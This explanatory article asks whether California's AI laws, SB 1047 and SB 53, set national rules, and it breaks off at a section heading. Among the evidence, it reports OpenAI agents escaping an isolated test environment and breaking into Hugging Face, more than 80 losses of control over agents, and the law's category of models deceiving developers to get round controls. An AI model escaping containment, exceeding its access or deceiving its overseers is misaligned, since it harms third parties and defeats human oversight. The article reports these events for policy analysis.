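# Does California set the United States' AI rules? The "California effect" claim and its evidence

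## What is the California effect, and when does it happen?

The California effect is the spread of a California rule beyond the state, because companies apply it everywhere or because other governments copy it. This older idea from political science underlies the claim that a California artificial intelligence (AI) law governs the whole US AI industry in practice, whatever Congress does. Supporters and opponents of the state's AI bills have both made that claim since 2024. They made it first about SB 1047, a safety and liability bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then about SB 53, a disclosure law for developers of the most powerful models that Newsom signed a year later.

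### Vogel, Bradford and the five conditions

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He argued that product standards could become stricter, at a time when many people expected global competition to produce a "race to the bottom" in which governments cut environmental and safety standards to keep their industries' costs low. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, set out the steps. A large, rich market bans products that fail its standards, so manufacturers elsewhere redesign their products to keep selling there. They then find it cheaper to make one product for every market than two, and some lobby their own governments for the stricter standard, which raises costs for local rivals that have not redesigned their products.

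This account attributes the effect mainly to California's size. In their radio report *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S*, for which they interviewed Vogel, Ma and Woods (2022) put the state's population at 39 million and said its residents accounted for roughly one in every eight dollars of US consumer spending in 2020.

The law professor Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), applied the same reasoning to the European Union (EU) and asked exactly when it holds. The Brussels effect is the same process with the EU as the source of the rule. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford gave five conditions, all of which have to be met:

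1. Market size. Companies cannot afford to stay out of the market.
2. Regulatory capacity. The government has institutions able to write detailed rules and enforce them.
3. Strict rules. Politicians are willing to go further than other jurisdictions do. A company that already meets a tougher standard somewhere else has nothing to change.
4. Targets that cannot easily leave. Capital can move abroad when rules tighten. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company cannot escape rules about what it sells to them by moving its offices.
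5. Non-divisibility. Making or running a separate version for one jurisdiction is impossible, or costs more than applying its rule everywhere.

In Bradford's view, Vogel's theory covered market size and economies of scale but left out regulatory capacity, whether the targets of regulation can leave, and every reason other than scale for keeping to a single version. Some of these reasons are legal. For example, two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority decides for all. Others are technical, as when engineers build privacy protections so deep into a service that they cannot switch them off by region. Some companies also worry about their reputation and do not want customers in one place to learn that customers in another get better treatment.

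Whether a company can avoid a California law by relocating depends on how the legislature drafts it. The commentary *SB 53*, from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state and warns that some might relocate if the rules became too burdensome. Relocating would free a company from a rule that applied only to businesses based in California, but a rule on products offered to Californians would still apply unless the company gave up those customers.

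### From company practice to other states' laws

A rule can spread in two ways. In a de facto effect, companies follow one jurisdiction's rule in places where no law requires it. In a de jure effect, other governments write a similar rule into their own law. Either can happen without the other. A legislature can copy a California statute that no company had applied outside the state, and companies can follow a rule nationwide for years without any other state adopting it.

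The first form can also lead to the second. Companies that already follow a rule everywhere lose little when other governments adopt similar laws, and they may gain an advantage over competitors that do not comply. Legislators can adopt the rule knowing that it will add little to those companies' costs. The standard example is German carmakers. In the 1980s, Germany pressed the European Commission for stricter limits on car emissions. Perkins and Neumayer recount that German manufacturers already built cars to the higher US standard for export. German voters were also alarmed about acid rain, so trade was only part of the explanation.

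Researchers have not settled how general the pattern is. In a statistical study of developing countries, Perkins and Neumayer found that countries exporting cars and car parts to markets with stricter emission limits tended to have stricter limits at home. They described earlier quantitative research as mixed. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that grew out of *Trading Up*, reports both movement towards stricter standards and continued divergence between countries.

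Inside the United States, the evidence for a California effect is weaker than the name suggests. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied states' overall spending on pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California." Even if California led on cars, other states followed it little, if at all, on pollution in general.

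### Car emissions: an effect that needs federal permission

California issered the first US limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), carmakers opposed the limits and, once they were law, argued that smoggy Los Angeles was a special case and nobody else needed to follow. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, the industry started asking for national standards. In testimony from the same period, later reprinted by the National Academies, a federal official said a manufacturer would dread one rule in Delaware, another in Maryland and a third in Pennsylvania: "You would go out of your mind."

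Congress authorised federal emission standards for new vehicles in 1965. Two years later, in the Air Quality Act, it barred states from setting their own, an overriding of state law by federal law known as preemption. The Congressional Research Service explains in *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) that only California may ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, under what is now Section 209 of the Clean Air Act. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Section 177 allows other states to adopt the standards for which California has a waiver. Those states may copy California or keep the federal standard, but they may not write a third. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could accept two standards but no more.

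Spencer Fane's *U.S. House Passes Congressional Review Act Resolutions*, another law firm's briefing, counts 17 states plus the District of Columbia that copied California's vehicle standards, none of which had to seek EPA approval of its own. The California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2021) lists New York first, from model year 1993, and Massachusetts second, from 1995. Vermont, Maine and Pennsylvania followed in 2000 and 2001. According to the same table, those five states together account for 12.8% of new US car sales and California accounts for 11.0%, so their adoption more than doubled the market covered by California's standards.

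So the best-known case of the California effect is largely de jure, and it works through a legal process that Congress created. Non-divisibility was also never complete, since for years carmakers sold some models in both a California version and a "49-state" version. California's later electric-vehicle rules are even easier to confine to the state, because they set the share of vehicles sold there that must be zero-emission. A carmaker can meet that quota without changing what it sells in Texas, unless Texas adopts the quota too.

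In May 2025 Congress revoked waivers it had allowed California to receive. It did so through three resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in the Senate cancel recent federal regulations, and President Trump signed them on June 12. *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the rules that lost their waivers: the phase-out of new gasoline cars by 2035, the requirement to sell more zero-emission trucks, and a limit on nitrogen oxides. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. California and ten other states sued, arguing that the Act does not apply because a waiver is not a regulation.

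That suit is still pending. In June 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers for possible repeal, one of them from 2009. Judge Beryl Howell blocked the move on September 2 with a preliminary injunction (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Republican senators asked an appeals court on November 4 to overturn the ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal the four waivers by simple majority, according to officials cited in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). Repeal would have barred California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions.

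California needed no waiver to pass its AI laws, so the comparison with cars is imperfect. But the car case does show that a large market was not enough to protect the state's rules once Congress and the car industry had both turned against them.

### Privacy: an effect that only partly happened

Privacy is the other precedent people cite for AI. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to see the personal data a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The Wharton commentary says the Act, like the car rules, "effectively became" a national benchmark, but it offers no evidence, and the evidence elsewhere is more mixed than that.

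Some companies extended the rights beyond California. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would honour the Act's core rights for all its customers in the United States. Others treated Californians separately. Facebook introduced a setting in 2020, Limited Data Use, that let businesses restrict what it did with data about people in California, and many companies' privacy policies still have a separate section of rights for California residents. This is roughly what Bradford's theory predicts, because customers exercise these rights by making a request, and a company can ask where they live before answering it. Bradford's own example of technical non-divisibility in privacy is the EU's requirement of "privacy by design", which affects how engineers build the product.

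About twenty other states had passed privacy laws by the mid-2020s, but they mostly did not copy California's text. Virginia's 2021 law became the usual template. Its drafters drew on a failed Washington State bill and borrowed terms from the EU's data protection regulation. Only the attorney general can enforce Virginia's law, whereas California lets people sue over some data breaches and has a dedicated privacy agency. The Virginia model is weaker on most points, but it requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, which California's law does not. California probably still helped put privacy on other legislatures' agendas.

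### One AI developer, three kinds of duty

California's market is large, its government can enforce rules, and its legislature has been willing to act where Congress has not. For AI, the uncertain condition is non-divisibility, which means that a company can't practically follow one rule in California and another elsewhere. Whether this condition holds depends on what a law requires. A developer might, for example, train one large model and offer it through a chatbot in all fifty states.

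Suppose first that California requires the developer to remove certain biology papers from the model's training data. Training happens once, before anyone uses the product, so the developer cannot put the papers back for users in Texas without training a second model. If a second training run costs $1 billion and the filtered model loses the company $100 million in sales outside California, the company will use the filtered model everywhere. If the lost sales came to $3 billion, it would train a second model or leave California. These figures are invented, but they show that non-divisibility depends on a comparison of costs, and that a sufficiently harsh rule can make a single model for everyone the more expensive choice.

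Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, uses this kind of duty to argue against state regulation. *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* contrasts it with California's rules on pork. A farmer can build new pens for pigs going to California, but training one model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else is "a billion dollar undertaking". He argues that laboratories cannot afford 50 training runs, each of which may last months, so one state's demands end up in the model everybody gets.

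The basic economics are sound. Fu and Phillips-Robins likewise describe model development as a national market, with high up-front costs and low costs for each additional customer. But developers would need 50 runs only if the states' demands contradicted one another. If the demands differ only in strictness, a single run that satisfies the strictest state satisfies them all. Some changes to a model's behaviour also don't require a new run. Developers adjust models after the main training, and they can filter the answers differently in each location at far lower cost.

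Now suppose that California requires the developer to publish a document. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework that says how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Once the document is on the company's website, people in any state can read it. Residents of other states automatically get the information, but the model they use stays the same unless the developer changes its practices, either to have something respectable to publish or because the law holds it to what it has written.

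The last duty is to show a notice telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine. The developer can use accounts and internet connections to work out roughly where its users are, so it can cheaply limit the notice to California. If it shows the notice nationwide, it will do so for convenience or reputation.

Frazier's argument therefore covers training requirements and conditions on release that a developer can meet only by changing the model. It does not cover the published document or the notice, and Frazier would leave states free to regulate how people use AI within their borders and "to specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts." When Fu and Phillips-Robins surveyed the field in September 2025, the few states considering rules for developers were mostly considering transparency rules, so Frazier's argument about training runs was largely against laws that states had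 not passed.

Researchers had drawn similar distinctions before California's AI bills existed. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to predict how far the EU's proposed AI Act would spread. They expected both de facto and de jure effects, but only for parts of the Act. Their predictions depended heavily on what they called "early forking". If compliance requires a fundamental change early in development, a company that also offers a non-compliant version elsewhere has to maintain two sets of technology from then on, so a single version becomes attractive. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They wrote that general-purpose models might also be affected, although the proposal did not class them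 as high-risk.

Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a "modest chance" that notices telling users they are dealing with AI would spread beyond Europe. They thought this could happen because removing labels elsewhere after adding them to AI content in Europe might look dishonest, not because of any engineering constraint. They also mentioned a possible "California Effect" in AI, meaning Californian regulation influencing federal regulation.

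## Who said California would set the nation's AI rules, and why?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Soon afterwards, in Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, an interviewer asked him whether California was about to become the "de facto federal regulator" of AI. Wiener rejected the label and said the state was protecting its own residents. But he added that, because of its economy and its role in technology, "we definitely set a standard for other states", and he hoped the federal government would eventually follow. This is a claim about a de jure effect. As evidence, Wiener cited the state's size and its record on data privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally), where it had "stepped in" after federal failure.

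### What SB 1047 would have required, and of whom

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing $500 million. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

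The attorney general could sue for damages and penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, a first violation could cost up to $20 million.

Most of these duties applied to the model itself, before any customer used it, so the non-divisibility argument was much stronger for SB 1047 than for a disclosure law.

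The bill's reach outside the state was less clear than either side suggested. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill's duties depended on "doing business in California", wherever the developer was located. But the bill defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model, and the definition did not mention California. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm, had already pointed to this omission and concluded that developers could escape the bill by leaving the state. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide who was right.

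### The 2024 debate

Supporters argued mainly that California should act because Congress had not. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, said that with Congress "paralyzed" California had "an indispensable role to play". The same release quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who called the state "a natural place" to start because the technology had taken off there. In KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, Wiener said he would love a single federal law but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. According to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), he was still making the argument in February 2026, listing privacy, net neutrality and the protection of minors on social media as subjects on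 which Congress had failed to pass laws.

These policy arguments give California a reason to act, but they are not evidence that anyone else would follow. Journalists were more willing to predict that others would. *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) said in March that the bill could become a "key benchmark for the industry" and set the tone for similar legislation around the country. The first would be a de facto effect and the second a de jure one. The evidence given for both was that federal legislation had stalled. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Michigan Public (2024) described it as a potential blueprint for national legislation, without saying who saw it that way.

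The best-known version from the other side is *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason before the veto. It argued that California's strict rules "effectively set de facto federal policy for the rest of the country" and that AI would be next. As evidence of the general pattern, it cited the state's 2018 privacy law and said that many companies find it easier to follow California's rules than to follow several sets. It did not name a company that had done so, and some companies gave Californians separate treatment instead. It made a better argument about AI itself, which was that a company can keep self-driving cars out of a state but usually cannot keep the development of a large language model out in the same way.

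Wiener and the Reason article shared the premise that California's technology rules shape what happens in the rest of the country. Wiener wanted this because Congress had not acted. The article treated it as harmful to innovation and cited Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, on other Californian proposals, including a ban on self-checkout in shops. Wiener was talking about California's influence on other governments, while the article was mostly about its influence on companies.

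Some opponents thought companies might avoid California rather than follow its rules nationwide. On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California." She cited Meta's recent decision to withhold an advanced model in Europe because of EU rules. OpenAI (2024) quoted her warning two weeks later and added that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument". In his reply to Lofgren, he said that people had made the same false prediction about the privacy law.

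If Lofgren was right, Californians would have lost access to some models under SB 1047 and little would have changed in the rest of the country, which is close to the opposite of a California effect. OpenAI also warned of a patchwork, as did Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for startups. A patchwork is a third outcome, in which companies face many conflicting rules because no single state's rule has become the national standard. The Reason article called this the "best-case scenario". Opponents could consistently fear all three outcomes, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

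### Newsom's veto

Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to reject the bill, a move Mission Local later described as unusual. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on more empirical evidence.

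Newsom did not object to California regulating a national industry. He said he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in the technology's national security implications, and wrote that "A California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren welcomed the veto for a different reason than Newsom had given, saying the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener regretted a "missed opportunity for California to once again lead" and again cited privacy and net neutrality (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

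### SB 53 and the language of blueprints

Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier models, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure and dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. In 2024 OpenAI had told Wiener that the federal government should regulate these models. But on 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to create "a national model for other states to follow". It proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both. This too is an argument for a policy. It assumes a de jure effect, because OpenAI wanted other states to copy California, provided that California's own rule deferred to standards written elsewhere.

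The same month, the R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* said that "The 'California Effect' Has Come for AI" and called on Congress to step in. It predicted that California's approach would spread to other states, but its main evidence was about companies. It quoted lawyers at Holland & Knight who expected manufacturers of healthcare AI to follow the more cautious jurisdictions, naming California and the EU. Their forecast is informed, but it concerns medical products and is weak evidence about developers of general-purpose models. The institute also complained that it was unclear which "large developers" SB 53 would cover. The final law settled this with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

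When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, he made two claims about its national influence in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025). He wrote that California's position in technology gave it an opportunity to offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", and that the law would give Californians, "and by extension, the nation", greater confidence that developers were acting responsibly. Only the first claim depends on other governments using the law as a model. His evidence for both was the number of AI companies and researchers in the state. He presented the law as a way of "pressing the federal government to act", and asked the legislature to align it with any future federal standards while keeping its "high bar".

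The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) went a little further, calling the law "a model for the nation to follow". In the same release, Wiener said California was stepping up "as a global leader on both technology innovation and safety", without predicting that others would copy it. Even the law's main industry supporter shared the opponents' worry about differing state rules. In Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, praised California's framework but said federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork".

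### What the analysts predicted

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that only California and the federal government had much capacity to bind frontier developers. Since Washington had largely declined to act, they wrote, California had "huge influence over national, and even global, AI policy". They thought SB 53 could be a blueprint for other governments because states often wait for another state to set a precedent. In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, could now argue that their state should at least match California. Singer disclosed that he had been a lead writer of the expert report that SB 53 drew on.

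MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, also predicted that Newsom's signature would give Hochul political cover to sign. It noted that she could ask for amendments to bring the two laws closer together, which would help states answer opponents' charge that they were creating a patchwork.

The predictions about companies had weaker support. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* states that SB 53 "effectively establishes a national compliance standard". Although worded as an observation, this is a forecast based on the reasoning that most major AI companies operate in California and, as with the privacy law, are "unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states." The privacy law is a poor precedent, since some companies did maintain different practices. The commentary also says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to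 do. If so, they may well behave the same way in every state, but California's law would not be the main cause.

Brookings also mistakenly said that no existing model came near the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which would have meant that the new national standard applied to none of them. Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had already passed the threshold.

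Wharton made the broadest prediction, that SB 53 was "likely to shape norms beyond its jurisdiction". It suggested that other states and perhaps federal agencies might borrow the law's definitions, and that investors and customers might press smaller companies to adopt similar practices voluntarily. Such pressure would be a de facto effect on companies that the law does not cover even in California. Wharton gave no examples of either, understandably so soon after the signing.

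### Axios and the state as a customer

In April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* predicted that companies would probably follow California's rules across the country as "a de facto national standard", despite the Trump administration's efforts to limit what states could regulate. It described a familiar pattern in which California acts first, companies adapt so that they can keep doing business there, and Congress fails to legislate. The article did not identify a company that had changed a product or policy outside California because of a Californian AI rule.

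Axios also described a second source of influence, the state government's purchasing. Newsom had just signed an executive order under which officials would draw up contracting practices that require AI companies to explain their policies on illegal content, bias in their models, and civil rights and free speech. California could also approve suppliers separately from the federal government. Policy specialists told Axios that the order might lack strong legal force but would influence companies anyway, because they all want to do business with California.

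Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said that companies wanting "access to the world's fourth-largest economy" would have to demonstrate responsible practices. That overstates the order's reach, because the order covers only sales to the state government. A company that refused the terms could still sell to every resident and private business in California. The order's pressure on companies therefore depends on how much AI the state buys and how much suppliers want the contracts, and the article gave no figures for either.

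## Have companies and other states followed California's AI law?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the predictions about it can be checked against nearly a year of company practice and state lawmaking.

### What SB 53 requires

The law places duties on two groups of companies. Its text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither definition mentions California, and nor does SB 1047's definition of a developer.

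Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers.

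Large developers must do more:

- publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year;
- publish any material modification of the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- summarise in each transparency report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

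Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company liable for it. SB 1047's penalties, which rose with the cost of training, could have been many times higher.

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law does not set a danger threshold, prescribe a test or forbid a release. Suppose a developer writes that it will withhold any model scoring above 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge. The attorney general can penalise it for releasing a model that scores 60. If the developer first raises its limit to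 70, the same release complies with the framework, and the developer has 30 days to publish the new limit and its reasons.

SB 53 can easily have effects nationwide, but those effects are limited. A developer has no reason to write a second framework for Texas, but how much Texans benefit from the first depends mostly on what the company chose to promise in it.

### Which companies changed their frameworks?

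Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks by the end of 2023, so a framework published in 2026 is not in itself evidence of California's influence. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The clearest response to SB 53 is a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that the framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The first came out just before the law took effect. Anthropic promises in the framework to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in wording almost identical to the law's. It has since withdrawn the first three versions, so readers cannot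 check the company's account of what it changed.

Anthropic has both this compliance framework and an older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, and some commitments have moved from the policy to the framework. Under the policy, Anthropic had expected its security audits to include independent testing by renowned experts. After a revision in 2026, the nearest equivalent was the framework's statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention the move. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough to cover both documents, but no court has ruled on whether a company with two frameworks is bound by both.

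Microsoft loosened a commitment in its framework in February 2026 to match regulation. It had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a yearly review, but so does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Microsoft did not say which it meant.

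xAI's case is also ambiguous. It issued a version of its framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and replaced it six months later. The new version dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test, in favour of general criteria for acceptable "systemic risk". That is the EU's term, while California's law refers to "catastrophic risk". Zhu counted 34 existing commitments that changed materially in this revision, 24 of them weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, and found no published explanation of any kind. SB 53 requires a justification for a "material modification" but does not define one, and Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

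These examples come from a larger comparison, for which Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had issued more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether a reader could tell from the company's own account of the revision alone that that specific commitment had changed, and in which direction.

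Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Under a strict test, the accounts failed to identify 64% of them. Under a lenient test, which gives credit for naming the general type of commitment that changed, they failed to identify 30%. The accounts omitted weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, at 70% against 52% under the strict test. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 entirely new commitments lowers that share to just under half.

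The study is good evidence that published frameworks change over time, but much weaker evidence about California's effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions with an account that predate SB 53 and 67% for the five later ones. The duty to justify changes therefore did not coincide with greater openness, but Zhu warns that so few revisions cannot support a causal claim. One of the five was by Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Claude models did much of the coding, on documents that included Anthropic's own, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models disagreed with Zhu most about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which affects the 64% figure more than the 30%.

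A company could meet SB 53's requirement and still score badly on Zhu's measure, because it must explain why its framework changed but need not list the changes. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic voluntarily publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but did not for its largest one.

### Alleged breaches and the suit against OpenAI

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its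 developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said these were missing.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He described the requirement as basically to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

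The dispute shows a problem with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. A company worried about penalties has a reason to make vague promises, which it can easily reinterpret, instead of precise ones that it could easily break.

In a more serious event in July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that the models involved included one OpenAI had not yet released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the break-in did not trigger SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

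The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack on another company's servers in which nobody is hurt can easily fall outside all four.

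On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Some of the allegations still resemble breaches of SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

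The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53's penalty section lacks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman, who objected that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

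If a judge orders OpenAI to contain its experiments better, people everywhere will benefit, because the company tests each model before anyone uses it. Californian law would then have a substantial national effect, but through general business law, much of it older than the AI industry, rather than through the AI statute that the debate has been about.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It is harder to know how much companies have reported under SB 53, because the law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised overviews of incidents starting in January 2027.

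### California, Seoul or Brussels?

Other governments and AI companies were already moving in the same direction before SB 53. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments on managing severe risks. The EU's code of practice then turned similar promises into something closer to regulation. According to Zhu, signatories must maintain a safety framework, reassess it at least every twelve months, record how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

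*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of AI rules and commitments, including six state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. All nine contain the same four elements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS attributes this to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies" rather than to one jurisdiction exporting its rules. It found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding bills failed.

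Some of the influence ran from companies to legislatures. During the main debates over the state bills, Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for lawmakers to use. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in the US bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so two states with the same threshold may both have borrowed it from that order.

The EU code poses a particular problem for the claim that California changed what companies do. CSIS found that the EU covers more models, more kinds of risk and more harms than any US state law. By Bradford's reasoning, a company that already meets the tougher standard needs to change little to meet the weaker one. For a company that signed the code, SB 53 mainly adds duties to the public and to California's agencies, and a possible penalty in the state.

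Better evidence for California's influence would be a change that only its law explains. Anthropic's 30-day promise comes close, because both the wording and the date match SB 53. Microsoft's yearly review is weaker evidence because two jurisdictions require it. Changes at companies that did not sign the EU code are also informative. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, yet its 2026 revision added 57 commitments, more than any other in Zhu's sample. But the EU's AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the code, and the same revision changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The most convincing evidence would be a company delaying a release or adding a safety test and attributing the decision to SB 53, which a comparison of published frameworks cannot show.

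### New York, Illinois and the pending bills

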